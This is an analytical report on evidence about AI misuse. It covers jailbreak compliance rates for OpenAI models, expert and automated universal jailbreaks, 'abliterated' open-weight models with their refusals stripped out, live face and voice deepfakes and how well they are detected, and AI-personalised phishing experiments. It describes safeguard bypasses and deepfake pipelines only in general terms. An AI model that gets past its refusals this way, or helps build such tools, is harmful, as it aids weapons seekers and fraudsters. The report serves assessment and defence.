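A month later, NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025) did report compliance rates, for far more dangerous requests. NBC News found a single jailbreak, which it did not disclose, and used it on several OpenAI models to obtain hundreds of answers about explosives and about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

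| OpenAI model | How the public could use it | Result with the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | ChatGPT's main model | Refused in all 20 tests |
| GPT-5 mini | ChatGPT's fallback after a usage limit | Complied 49% of the time |
| o4-mini | Older model still offered in ChatGPT | Complied 93% of the time |
| oss-20b and oss-120b | Free download | Complied 243 times out of 250 (97.2%) |

The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini mattered to the public because ChatGPT switched between them. It moved free users who sent more than ten messages in five hours to the smaller model, which had much weaker protection. A product can therefore comply with harmful requests that the company's best model would reliably refuse. GPT-5's record is also not conclusive, because a model that complied with one in ten harmful requests would still refuse 20 in a row about 12 per cent of the time.

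NBC News also tried the jailbreak on Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok, which all declined to provide weapons information. That counts in their favour, but the comparison was uneven because the journalists used a jailbreak they had already found to work on OpenAI's models. A different jailbreak might have worked on Claude and failed on ChatGPT. The refusals also don't show how the four models would have responded to a jailbreak designed for them.

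NBC's journalists asked Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University, to review ten replies about biological weapons from oss-120b. Batalis found that individual steps often appeared correct but seemed to come from different sources and were unlikely to work as a complete set. The downloadable models had the highest compliance rate in the test, but the only answers with a published expert review looked unusable as a plan.

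ChatGPT still gave dangerous answers in April 2026, when a reporter for Mother Jones (2026) opened a free account and posed as someone planning a mass shooting. It resisted at first, then gave extensive advice during a conversation of about 20 minutes, and eventually stopped cooperating. A grader who saw only the beginning or end of the conversation would have recorded a refusal.

### How much effort a jailbreak takes

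A compliance rate describes how a model responds to one set of requests. The UK AI Security Institute also measures how long its experts need to defeat a model's safeguards. Working with the leading companies, the experts pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. They had found one in every system they had tested by December 2025, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

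The effort needed to jailbreak models had risen steeply for requests about biological misuse. The report compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert defeated the earlier model's safeguards in ten minutes, using a publicly known weakness. The later model took more than seven hours and a new jailbreak, about 40 times the effort, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. This is the best public evidence that developers can make jailbreaks harder to find, but it covers only two models and the kind of misuse that companies guard against most heavily.

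Jailbreaks for other kinds of request were often much easier to find, and a model sometimes answered a malicious question without one. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to jailbreak. More capable models were not noticeably harder to jailbreak. In a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in models' resistance. AISI attributes most of the rest to how much work each developer puts into its defences.

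Companies have reasons not to refuse more requests. Dave Willner, who once led OpenAI's trust and safety team, told Reuters that they balance refusing too much against refusing too little to stay competitive. GAO also found that developers' incentives mostly favour performance over security. Refusing more often also makes models less useful to honest users, especially in cybersecurity. Anthropic wants people to be able to scan their own code for flaws with Fable 5, but much of the knowledge involved would be equally useful to an intruder. The company has published its reasoning on which requests to refuse and invited outside researchers to report jailbreaks that get past those refusals.

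AISI found that jailbroken models gave answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. The safeguards therefore delay attackers more than they weaken the help attackers eventually get. AISI cautions, however, that a model's compliance does not show whether its information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

The evidence from 2026 does not show steady improvement. In February, the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, according to its list of publications. Seven hours of expert labour is a serious obstacle for most people, but less of one when software can do the searching. The method presumably also helps developers, who can train their systems against the attacks it finds. It is hard to tell from outside the companies whether attackers or developers gain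 more from automation.

### Copies that no longer refuse

A hosted model's refusal rate is meaningful because the company controls the version everyone uses. An open-weight model has no single refusal rate, since anyone who has the weights can alter them. Compliance therefore depends on the particular copy, and little can be inferred from a test of the developer's original release about the altered versions that other people upload.

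Making such a copy has become easy. Andrew Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request. An NPR report on WYSU (2026), a public radio station, says that removing a model's guardrails used to take time and deep expertise but became far more accessible in the months before May 2026.

Most people who want an altered model do not have to make one, because Hugging Face hosts thousands. Stokel-Walker reports that the site's rules prohibit models designed to break into systems or write malicious code. A model that refuses nothing was not necessarily designed for either purpose. In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for offensive cyber operations. The same maker still offered another altered version, advertised as refusing only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests. Hugging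 Face did not explain why it had removed one and left others.

The maker of an abliterated model advertises a low refusal rate, which a safety researcher would report as a failure. The rate doesn't measure whether the model's answers are right. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, defended such models to Stokel-Walker, saying that an altered model is just "an answering machine", which people need not use for anything harmful. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but saw a difference between that and distributing the altered models to everyone.

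*While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) describes Abliteration, a Palo Alto start-up founded in 2025 that sells access to AI it promises "doesn't say no". At the end of August 2026, the company launched a model built on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model released earlier that month. Customers send their questions through a web browser or from their own software, so they don't need the skill to alter a model or the hardware to run one. In a TechCrunch test, the company's AI agreed to write code for stealing saved passwords and to help cultivate a dangerous pathogen (Wright, 2026, *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its 'Unrestricted AI'*). Neither answer comes with a published assessment of whether it would have worked.

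The company says it serves people who defend computer systems. Its co-founder, who goes by Devon, argued that defenders need to imitate attackers to "move as fast as possible", according to SC Media's summary of the TechCrunch report. The argument has some merit, since security testers write attack code for a living and ordinary chatbots refuse their requests, but that is no reason for them to need help with a pathogen. In October, the company launched a cheaper model, built on one of DeepSeek's, during a rush to repair two serious flaws in the programming language used by about seven in ten websites.

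Hansen told NBC News in October 2025 that another model would inevitably come along that was just as powerful but "doesn't bother with these guardrails". Less than a year later, Abliteration was selling a version of GLM-5.3 without many of the usual safeguards. Wright quotes a warning from Anthropic that governments and other groups will probably use models like GLM-5.3 to cause real harm. However, Anthropic competes with the model's developer, and Wright (2026), in *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China*, argues that fears about open-weight models are at least as much about winning the AI race as about safety.

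An altered copy of a model is no more capable than the original. The UK AI Security Institute reports that it and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly assessed the open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026 and found that the model trailed the leading closed American models in cybersecurity.

Removing hazardous material from the training data may therefore protect an open-weight model better than refusals do. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of this approach on open-weight protein models. Filtering was effective and selective, but its effects did not necessarily last after fine-tuning. Someone who has the missing data, and the skill to train a model on it, may be able to restore the knowledge. Doing so is much harder than downloading an abliterated copy, and most people who now rely on such copies would be unable to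 do it. However, protein models are a specialised case, and AISI had cautioned a year earlier that it was unclear how precisely filtering could be targeted in practice.

### What account monitoring can catch

AI companies have responded to these tests by saying that refusals are only one of their defences. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company relies on "multiple safety layers" and has investigators who watch for abuse and cut off the people responsible. Anthropic said it may suspend or end a user's access if it detects phishing. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic told NBC News that their safeguards could include alerting an employee or the police when a user seemed intent on causing harm.

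A researcher who records that a chatbot wrote a scam email has tested the model's answer, but usually stops before the company has had time to act on it. A criminal who kept asking might lose the account. How much closing accounts helps depends on the crime. Someone planning a biological attack would probably need many answers over weeks, and each question gives the company another chance to notice. A fraudster can get one good email in a minute and send it to thousands of people, so closing the account afterwards achieves little.

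Outsiders also cannot see how often monitoring works. Heiding and Lermen note that OpenAI has reported disrupting more than forty malicious networks, but the number it missed is unknown. They consider the companies' efforts inconsistent and think the law should require them. Closing an account may not remove the threat either. According to the AI-generated summary of an incident in the OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026), OpenAI suspended the offending accounts but did not notify the authorities.

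None of this applies to a model downloaded and run privately. When another company hosts the model, it could monitor its customers but may choose to keep no records. Wright reports that Abliteration advertises its cheaper model with "zero input/output retention", so an investigator would find no stored conversations after an attack.

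## Real-time deepfakes of faces and voices

Much of the software for imitating faces and voices live is free, runs on the user's own computer and converts whatever face or voice it receives, so refusals are rarely an obstacle. It is harder to tell whether the imitation would convince someone who did not know about it.

### How a live imitation works

In a live face swap, an operator talks in front of a camera while software alters each frame of the video. The software finds the operator's face and measures its expression, the angle of the head and the position of the eyes and mouth. A model that has learned the target's appearance from photographs or video then draws the target's face in the same position, and the software blends it into the frame. The video call receives these altered frames instead of the camera's original video. *Deepfake Videos in the Wild* (2021) explains that a face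 swap keeps the original expression, pose and background, so the operator's shoulders and room remain visible. Lyu (2025), in *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake*, attributes recent gains in video realism partly to models that separate a person's identity from their movements, so that one performance can animate many different faces.

Live voice conversion relies on a similar separation. *Realtime AI-Supported Voice Conversion (Deepfake) and its applications on Vishing* describes a system that Alobera, López and Lasa built at the security company NCC Group. ("Vishing" is phishing by voice call.) One component separates the words from the characteristics of the speaker's voice, and another tracks the pitch. The system then rebuilds the speech with the target's vocal characteristics and sends it into the phone call or meeting. The operator still supplies the words, the timing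 and much of the intonation, so even an accurate clone can sound wrong if the operator doesn't talk like the target. This is presumably why NCC Group's caller studied the target's speech rhythms beforehand.

Real-time deepfakes are hard to produce because the software has to work with very little delay. Video at 30 frames a second leaves about 33 milliseconds for each frame, and software that falls behind produces a stuttering picture. Voice conversion has to collect a short stretch of sound before processing it. A longer stretch gives the model more information but delays every reply. People usually answer each other within a fraction of a second, so a regular pause of a second or two feels odd even if the voice is perfect. A faster computer shortens the delay but costs more, while a simpler model shortens it but lowers quality. Separate software also processes the sound and picture, and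 if they fall out of sync, the lips no longer match the words. Alobera and colleagues had this problem when they looked into video. At the time of writing, they had found no live system that cloned face and voice together as well as they had cloned voice alone.

The maker of a recorded deepfake can spend hours on a ten-second clip, discarding bad attempts and retouching the rest, but can't use the clip to respond to questions. Before live voice conversion became practical, according to Alobera and colleagues, a fraudster on the phone had to play prepared sentences or type replies for a synthetic voice to read out, which caused unnatural pauses. A live deepfake lets the operator respond, but the quality is lower and mistakes can't be corrected. The other person can't replay those mistakes, though, unless someone is recording the call.

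### Demonstrations to people who knew

Gal Zror, a research manager at the security company CyberArk, gave an early public demonstration at the hacker convention DEF CON 31 in August 2023. According to IT Brew's *At DEF CON 31, deepfakes go real time*, he took on the face and voice of CyberArk's chairman, Udi Mokady. He also appeared on stage as the convention's founder, Jeff Moss, and announced that DEF CON was cancelled. Zror said he was no expert in machine learning and had taught himself over a few months, using open-source tools. He needed a few minutes of video of the target, one minute of audio and a powerful graphics card. The voice took a few hours to prepare and the face a few days. The result had a slight lag, and it could fail when a hand or glasses covered part of the face. The software also handled hair poorly, so Zror used a separate video filter to look bald as Mokady.

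Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection, has staged several demonstrations. In October 2024 it imitated Elon Musk live for the magazine WIRED. Khambholia, a member of its red team, reports that at DEF CON 34, in 2026, the team cloned a voice for live use in about 15 minutes with basic open-source tools and ordinary hardware. At the next stand, visitors watched software replace their own faces live. Zror needed a few hours, but he was teaching himself and a professional team should be quicker, so the two times aren't strictly comparable. Khambholia gives no figure for the delay and describes no test of whether the live voice would have fooled anybody.

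In February 2025, MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), a student group, took a calling system with no human operator to an exhibition for congressional staff, supported by Representative Bill Foster. MAIA's *Congressional Exhibition on Advanced AI, Feb 2025* describes how the software collected public information about a business, phoned it and held a conversation meant to waste its time. A language model composed the replies and a synthetic voice spoke them. MAIA planned to play recordings of earlier calls and, when feasible, to place a live one. The businesses had volunteered, so their reactions are weak evidence of how an unsuspecting receptionist would respond. MAIA described the system as low-latency but gave no measurement. The group has no detection product to sell, but it used the exhibit to argue for compulsory watermarks in synthetic voices.

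The threat that MAIA demonstrated also differs from impersonation. A system that makes thousands of calls at once could block a government office's phone lines without imitating a particular person. It would only have to keep each person who answers talking for a minute or two.

### NCC Group's calls to people who did not know

NCC Group's demonstration is more informative because the people who answered the phone did not know about it. The company sells simulated attacks, which clients authorise to test their own staff. In September 2025, Lasa, Alobera and López reported in *Voice Impersonation and DeepFake Vishing in Realtime* that as little as five minutes of recorded speech was enough for a realistic clone. The recordings came from public sources such as corporate blogs and social media, and the team had to remove background noise and other people's voices. In a proof of concept, a laptop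 with a modest graphics card could train the model in a few hours.

Alobera and colleagues say that they have used the technique successfully on many jobs. Callers with cloned voices obtained confidential information and persuded staff in important positions to reset passwords and change email addresses. In the authors' judgment, it would not be reasonable to expect the victims to notice. (For a clip that the public can hear, Siân John lent the team her voice.)

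In NCC Group's test calls, real employees acted on instructions given in a cloned voice during their normal working day, but it is unclear how much the clone contributed. The caller was a specialist in deception who had studied the company's procedures, and the victim's phone could display the impersonated person's number. Fraudsters talked help desks into resetting passwords long before anyone could clone a voice. A fair test would include calls by the same specialist, with the same story and faked number, but in an ordinary voice. NCC Group reports no such comparison, no count of failed calls and no figure for the delay. It also sells these tests, so it has a commercial reason to publicise the successes.

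### How well people recognise fakes

Presenters often call a deepfake convincing without saying what test it passed. People may have judged whether a clip was real or synthetic (a naturalness test) or whether two clips came from the same person (an identity test). A generic synthetic voice may sound natural without resembling anyone the victim knows, and an imperfect clone may still fool a help desk that has never heard the real person speak.

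In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested whether listeners could tell a cloned voice from the original speaker's, and whether they could recognise a clone as synthetic. They used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 people, who had recorded themselves reading sentences and answering questions. In the first test, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips, without knowing that some were synthetic, and judged whether both were of the same person. The median listener said they were for 83 per cent of pairs containing a clone and its original, 100 per cent of pairs of real clips from one speaker, and 11 per cent of pairs from two real people with similar voices. In the second test, another 300 listeners judged whether voices were real or synthetic, and correctly identified 61 per cent of the clones and 67 per cent of the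 real voices.

Later work suggests that listeners recognise real voices less reliably than the 100 per cent figure implies. For *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) collected almost 125,000 judgments from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 public figures. Listeners judged two real recordings of one speaker to be the same person in only 69 per cent of responses, ten percentage points more than for a clone and a real recording (59 per cent). For two different people, the figure was 26 per cent. The real recordings came from different interviews, whereas Barrington and colleagues' speakers all recorded themselves with the same web application, which probably made their clips easier to match.

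In the largest recent naturalness test, an online game, Müller and Choong (2026) collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 players on clips from 138 speech systems (*Eroding Trust in Real Speech*). For video, *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) reports a test in which 195 people judged a mix of deepfakes and real footage.

| Study | Participants and material | Correct on fakes | Correct on real ones |
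|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 listeners, short voice clips | 61% | 67% |
| Müller and Choong | 1,768 listeners, short voice clips | 71% | 64% |
| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | 195 viewers, videos | 72% | 79% |

A person who guessed would score 50 per cent, so people can hear or see some difference between real and fake. But all these participants knew they were looking for fakes, and they still accepted between 28 and 39 per cent of them as real. In the video study, they were as confident about the deepfakes as about the real footage, so their confidence would not have helped them tell the two apart.

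Lyu, who runs a media forensics laboratory at the University at Buffalo, wrote in December 2025 that voice cloning had crossed an "indistinguishable threshold". Müller and Choong's players still did a little better than guessing, even on commercial speech generators, where they did worst. They called 61 per cent of those clips fake, but also 36 per cent of the genuine ones. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* reports a similar result. Its listeners tended to label clones as human, but overall they did not find AI voices more human than real ones.

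Müller and Choong draw attention to the mistakes about real speech. In a 2021 version of the game, players had identified 73 per cent of the real clips, against 64 per cent in 2026, while their accuracy on fakes hardly changed. The authors conclude that people have begun to distrust genuine recordings. If so, deepfakes also do harm by letting people dismiss authentic evidence. The comparison has weaknesses, however. The players chose themselves, the game showed the more difficult fakes more often, and at least some of the real recordings in the 2026 version were newer than the 2021 study. Harder recordings could account for part of the drop. (Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells synthetic speech.)

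In two tests, people scored below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played 16 short openings of scam calls to 22 people, who classified only 37.5 per cent correctly. At DEF CON 34, hundreds of security professionals judged 30 images and videos in a quiz by Reality Defender, and averaged fewer than 15 right. A group that does consistently worse than guessing must be relying on misleading cues. In Bhatti and colleagues' study, the likely reason is that the human speakers read from a script with the "ums" and pauses written in, which can easily sound artificial. The study also used only two human speakers and two synthetic voices, and neither synthetic voice was a clone of a particular person. Reality Defender chose every item in its quiz, so the low average may partly reflect its choice of unusually good fakes or odd-looking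 real pictures.

How well people spot fake faces depends heavily on the software used and on whether the face moves. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) showed 524 people still pictures of real and invented faces. Participants judged about 57 per cent correctly when the fakes came from a model published in 2020, 89 per cent when they came from a 2024 model and 78 per cent when they came from GPT-5. The newer pictures looked too polished. Moving faces may give people more clues. *Is this real?* found that people performed at chance on still faces but better than a detection algorithm on deepfake videos.

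*You Can't Spot a Deepfake* (Arisoy, Huq and colleagues, 2026) tested face swaps of celebrities on 24 people. Participants accepted 27 per cent of the altered clips as authentic, and 32 per cent when the celebrity was familiar, but they recognised 95 per cent of human look-alikes as impostors. With so few participants, the effect of familiarity may not replicate. If it does, knowing the chief executive's face well might not protect an employee from being fooled. The clips were silent and viewers could take as long as they liked, so the study did not test voices or the pressure of a real call.

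Training helps somewhat. Guo and colleagues taught some participants the typical faults of one image generator, which raised accuracy on GPT-5's pictures from 82 to 94 per cent, with no significant decline five months later. General training was less reliable, and accuracy on pictures from the 2024 model fell from 88 to 81 per cent. Training seems to help less with voices. Müller and Choong's players improved by about four percentage points with practice and then levelled off, and in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* a short course did not improve listeners' judgments. An employee also cannot know which program an attacker will use.

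### Why a call differs from a test

Laboratory participants know they are looking for fakes, and often about half of what they see or hear is synthetic, whereas a finance clerk has other things to think about and almost all the calls they have taken were genuine. Alex Lisle, Reality Defender's chief technology officer, said conditions in the DEF CON quiz were "as favorable as they will ever be". Barrington and colleagues likewise expect people to be easier to fool when they are not concentrating on the voice. An experiment reported in PsyPost's *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes even with prior warnings* supports this view. People who came across a deepfake while browsing were unlikely to notice anything unusual, and even in a group that had been warned, 78 per cent failed to pick out the fake.

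Zror pointed out that an attacker could also blame glitches on a poor connection, a familiar excuse on video calls. A blurred jawline that would be evidence of a fake in a high-resolution laboratory clip looks like the result of bad Wi-Fi in a video call. Lyu thinks deepfakes can reliably fool non-experts in low-resolution calls.

The effect of pressure is harder to study. In *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), 60 people went through a simulated phone scam, and half of them received a single warning. The warned group was slightly more suspicious, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the sample was too small to rule out a useful effect. Evidence on context is mixed. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a study in which political content changed how students judged recordings. *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (Erscoi and Kinnunen, 2026) varied the instructions,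 emotional setting and labels on speech clips for 47 listeners and found no significant overall effect on detection. None of these experiments tested people on a live call with someone who claimed to be their boss and wanted money by a deadline.

Some differences between listening tests and real calls favour the victim. Barrington and colleagues' clips lasted about five seconds on average, and listeners did better with longer clips and with unscripted speech. In a small follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 57 per cent for scripted clips and 77 per cent for unscripted ones. Barrington and colleagues suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking by asking open-ended questions. This is sensible advice against a system that reads out text, but it may work less well against live voice conversion, where the hesitations come from a real speaker. Even then, a long conversation would give the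 operator more chances to get a fact wrong.

The victim may also know the impersonated person well. In almost four-fifths of the judgments in Tang and Groh's study, the listener had not correctly named the speaker, and earlier research suggests that people match familiar voices more accurately. A clone that fools strangers might therefore fail with a spouse, though NCC Group's results suggest that it could still fool a colleague.

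### Automatic detection

Software can detect deepfakes better than people can. Müller and Choong's detector classified 94.5 per cent of the clips correctly, over 20 percentage points better than the players. Detectors learn from examples of real and synthetic media to recognise the traces a particular generator leaves, such as flicker between frames, unnatural skin texture or patterns in the sound. They may therefore miss fakes from a new generator that leaves different traces, or fakes whose traces compression has erased.

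Deepfake detectors are less accurate on unfamiliar material. *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks* (2025) compares detectors on collections of deepfakes from 2019 to 2025. It measures how often a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real video, so 50 per cent is equivalent to guessing. One detector scored 99.4 per cent on a 2019 collection and 53.6 per cent on a 2025 one. The kind of fake also matters. In *Celeb-DF++* (2025), detectors trained only on one set of face swaps averaged about 72 per cent on other methods, including ones that animate a whole face.

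Deepfakes that people have shared online are also difficult to detect. The usual test is Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection from social media. According to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), no commercial system reached 90 per cent accuracy on it, and *VendorBench-100* (2026) notes that such results are well below what vendors advertise. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, report 82 per cent accuracy for the best commercial detector and 61 to 69 per cent for three open-source ones. They reached 81 per cent by adjusting the settings of a simple open-source method, so at least part of the commercial advantage came from careful tuning.

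Reality Defender's own result should be read alongside these figures. Khambholia reports that its detector flagged every clip from the DEF CON face-swap stand, with at least 99.8 per cent confidence. High confidence does not establish accuracy, and a detector that flagged everything, real or fake, would also catch every fake. To judge the detector's accuracy, we would also need to know how many unaltered faces it would have flagged at the same stand.

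Deepfakes are harder to detect in a live call because the detector has only a few seconds and the picture quality varies with the network. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (Kohler, Vijaykumar and Imtiaz, 2025) describes software that estimates where on the screen the other person is looking, a cue that only a call provides. People's eyes follow a pattern in conversation that a deepfake does not reproduce well. In tests with 47 volunteers, the software was right about 82 per cent of the time. It caught 99 per cent of deepfakes made with one face-swapping method but only 73 per cent of those made with a better one designed for live use. The method also needed controlled lighting, and Kohler and colleagues warn that it could mistake people with a squint for deepfakes.

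In August 2026 Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, presented a warning system for video calls. It analyses picture and sound together and continuously shows participants how likely it is that they are talking to a deepfake. The developers trained it on material with the compression, blur filters and fluctuating quality of real calls. It can run on a powerful laptop, so a confidential meeting doesn't have to pass through an outside server. The system is still a proof of concept, and the announcement gives no error rate. Martin Steinebach, who leads the department responsible, does not present it as sufficient on its own. After a warning, users still have to ask the other person specific questions or call them back on another channel.

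False alarms could make such a system useless even if it were fairly accurate. Suppose one call in 1,000 is a deepfake and a detector is right 82 per cent of the time about both real and fake callers. In 10,000 calls, it would catch about eight of the ten deepfakes and wrongly flag about 1,800 genuine callers. Fewer than one warning in 200 would be correct, and employees would soon ignore the warnings. With 99 per cent accuracy, about one warning in 11 would be correct. A company might accept that rate for large bank transfers, but probably not for every meeting.

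Even a perfect detector might not prevent a fraud. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, point out that the warning may come after the victim has paid, or the victim may ignore it. They propose measuring the share of attacks a defence stops before the victim complies and the share of genuine calls it leaves alone.

### Checks that do not depend on spotting the fake

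A recipient can check a request without deciding whether the caller is synthetic, most simply by hanging up and ringing the person on a number already on file. NCC Group's *The rising threat of vishing attacks and deepfakes* explains that faking a caller's number is simple, so the number on the screen is not evidence of who is calling. Faking a number doesn't redirect outgoing calls, so a call to the number on file reaches the real person unless the attacker has also taken over their phone line or account.

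Questions can also expose a deepfake. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) recommends spontaneous questions because deepfake systems often stumble when they have to go off script, but a person speaking through a live voice clone can improvise. Asking about something only the real person would know is a better check because it tests the caller's knowledge rather than the software. Ho and colleagues describe two cases in which the quality of the imitation made no difference. The recipient of a call from a supposed Ferrari executive stopped the fraud by asking a question only the real executive could answer, and a suspected deepfake job applicant in Japan withdrew when the employer required attendance in person.

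Researchers at New York University are working on a technical version of the same idea. NYU's *Real-time video Deepfake scams are here. This tool attempts to zap them* compares it to a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots. The caller has to pass a challenge that is easy for a person but hard for deepfake software. Passing a hand across the face disrupted Zror's imitation in 2023, so it would have been a good challenge then. Zror regarded such weaknesses as temporary, so challenges that depend on them will need regular replacement. Lyu puts more hope in cryptographic signatures that show where a recording came from. Ho and colleagues object that re-encoding or screen capture can remove this information, and that a video's origin does not reveal the sender's intentions.

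Calling back also has drawbacks. It takes time, the real person may not answer, and a junior employee may find it awkward to doubt a senior one. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* observes that many victims had a moment of doubt but overrode it out of politeness or obedience. It therefore advises employers to give staff explicit permission to pause and get a second opinion. Zror similarly said in 2023 that employees should be ready to tell even the chief executive that they need another verification. A fixed rule makes this easier. If every payment, password reset and change of bank details requires a call back, few genuine calls are affected, and employees can verify a request without accusing a senior colleague of being a deepfake.

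## Whether AI-written phishing works on real recipients

Researchers can test phishing on real people far more easily than deepfake calls, because employers already send their staff harmless phishing emails and researchers can use AI to write some of them. Most chatbots will write a phishing email after a little persuasion. It is harder to find out how many people click on it, and how many would have clicked on an email written by a person. Researchers usually report a click rate, which is the share of messages or recipients that produced a click.

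### A field experiment on 7,741 university staff

The best evidence comes from an experiment on 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a technical university in Germany. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues describe it in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, a paper for the USENIX Security conference in August 2026. The experiment was part of the university's regular phishing training, so nobody could opt out, and the researchers counted clicks anonymously.

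Their software started with only each employee's email address. It searched the web for the address, read the first five results, and found public information about 4,010 employees, or 52 per cent. For most of them, language models condensed the results into a profile, picked a plausible sender from a set of invented ones, such as a conference organiser, and wrote a matching email. The researchers ran small open-weight models (3 to 14 billion parameters) on their own hardware, as a criminal might do to avoid monitoring. Human reviewers checked every email before it went out and removed four that contained inappropriate material.

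A senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote to another 100 randomly chosen people from the same group. The researcher spent five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing, and used the same invented senders as the models. Almost everyone else got one of two generic emails, either a fake password reset that a person had adapted from the university's earlier training or an invitation to a staff survey that GPT-4o had written.

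Czybik and colleagues report click rates of 10.0 per cent for the AI's personalised emails, 24.2 per cent for the researcher's, and 3.7 and 4.1 per cent for the generic emails by AI and by a person. (The 10.0 per cent is a share of the emails sent, while the other rates are shares of those delivered. As a share of delivered emails, it would be 10.4 per cent.)

The researcher clearly did better than the AI. Only 99 of the handwritten emails arrived, so their true click rate could be from about 17 to 34 per cent, but even 17 per cent is well above the AI's result. The two generic emails did about equally well, which suggests that AI's writing alone gives it little advantage. However, there was only one email of each kind, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the author from the effect of the topic, a password reset or a survey.

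### How much the tailoring added

Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalised AI phishing "almost triples the click rate". BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, an announcement from the Berlin institute where two of the authors work, puts the increase at 2.4 times. Both figures overstate the effect of personalisation, because the two groups of recipients also differed. Everyone who got a personalised email had left some trace on the web, whereas about 85 per cent of those who got a generic one had not.

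The researchers had anticipated this problem and sent generic emails to 600 people for whom public information was available, so their detailed results allow a fairer comparison.

| Email | Recipients' public information | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | Yes | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a researcher | Yes | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, by AI | Yes | 264 | 18 | 6.8% |
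| Generic, by a person | Yes | 283 | 14 | 4.9% |
| Generic, by AI | No | 1,471 | 47 | 3.2% |
| Generic, by a person | No | 1,635 | 65 | 4.0% |

People who had public information about them clicked on 5.9 per cent of the generic emails (32 of 547), compared with 3.6 per cent for people without any. One likely reason is that more people in the first group regularly read their university email. Emails to people without public information also failed to arrive more often, which suggests that some of their accounts were no longer in use.

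Among people about whom public information was available, the AI's personalised emails got 1.8 times as many clicks as the generic ones, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 1.2 to 2.5. They got about 1.5 times as many clicks as the AI's generic email alone, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p ≈ 0.06). Tailoring by AI probably does increase clicks, but the evidence supports less than a doubling.

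The personalised emails also differed in subject, as most were about academic life, such as conferences, seminars and collaborations. Nobody received a generic conference invitation, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of personal details from that of a more interesting topic. The subject and timing of an email matter at this university. Two fake password emails in its 2024 training had click rates of 5.3 and 7.0 per cent, both higher than the very similar one in the experiment.

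Other features of the experiment probably kept the click rates down. The university regularly trains its staff on phishing and had told them a week earlier that more training was coming. The models were also weak by the standards of late 2026. Czybik and colleagues tried ChatGPT on a few consenting people, and it produced better profiles than the local models. They treat the researcher's 24.2 per cent as an upper bound on what better models could achieve, but there is little reason to think that one person working for seven minutes reached that limit.

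### When personal detail helps and when it hurts

The researchers divided the recipients of the AI's personalised emails into three groups of similar size, according to the length of the profile the software had written about each person. People with short and medium profiles clicked on 12.7 and 12.1 per cent of the emails respectively, while people with long profiles clicked on 6.3 per cent. The researchers had expected more public information to make the emails more convincing.

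Czybik and colleagues attribute this to the models. A model given only a few facts about someone tended to repeat them directly, and the email stayed close to what the person did, whereas a model given a lot of material paraphrased more and drifted off the subject. Their measurements are consistent with this explanation, but some of the differences are tiny. The typical email reused 17 per cent of the words in a long profile, compared with 18 per cent for the shorter ones.

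Alternatively, people with long profiles may be harder to fool. Many are presumably senior academics, who receive plenty of dubious conference invitations. They clicked on 5.5 per cent of the generic emails, about the same as the other two groups, so they were not noticeably warier of phishing in general. But that figure rests on only ten clicks, and they might still have been especially wary of invitations. Whatever the reason, tailoring the emails raised this group's click rate by less than one percentage point.

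Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, varied how much detail about the recipient each email contained. They recruited 180 working adults in the United States and told them they would be judging simulated phishing emails. GPT-4o wrote eight emails for each participant, two at each of four levels of detail. The least detailed emails mentioned only the person's employer. The second level added a name and job title, the third added the person's duties, and the fourth added a colleague and a shared project. Participants rated how convincing each email was and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

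Participants said they would open the link in 31.9 per cent of responses at the lowest level of detail and 43.0 per cent at the highest. The middle levels were not clearly different from the lowest, so most of the increase seems to come from naming a colleague and a project. Among responses that rejected the link, more detail also reduced the share that chose to report the email, from 37 to 28 per cent. Security teams often depend on such reports to warn other employees.

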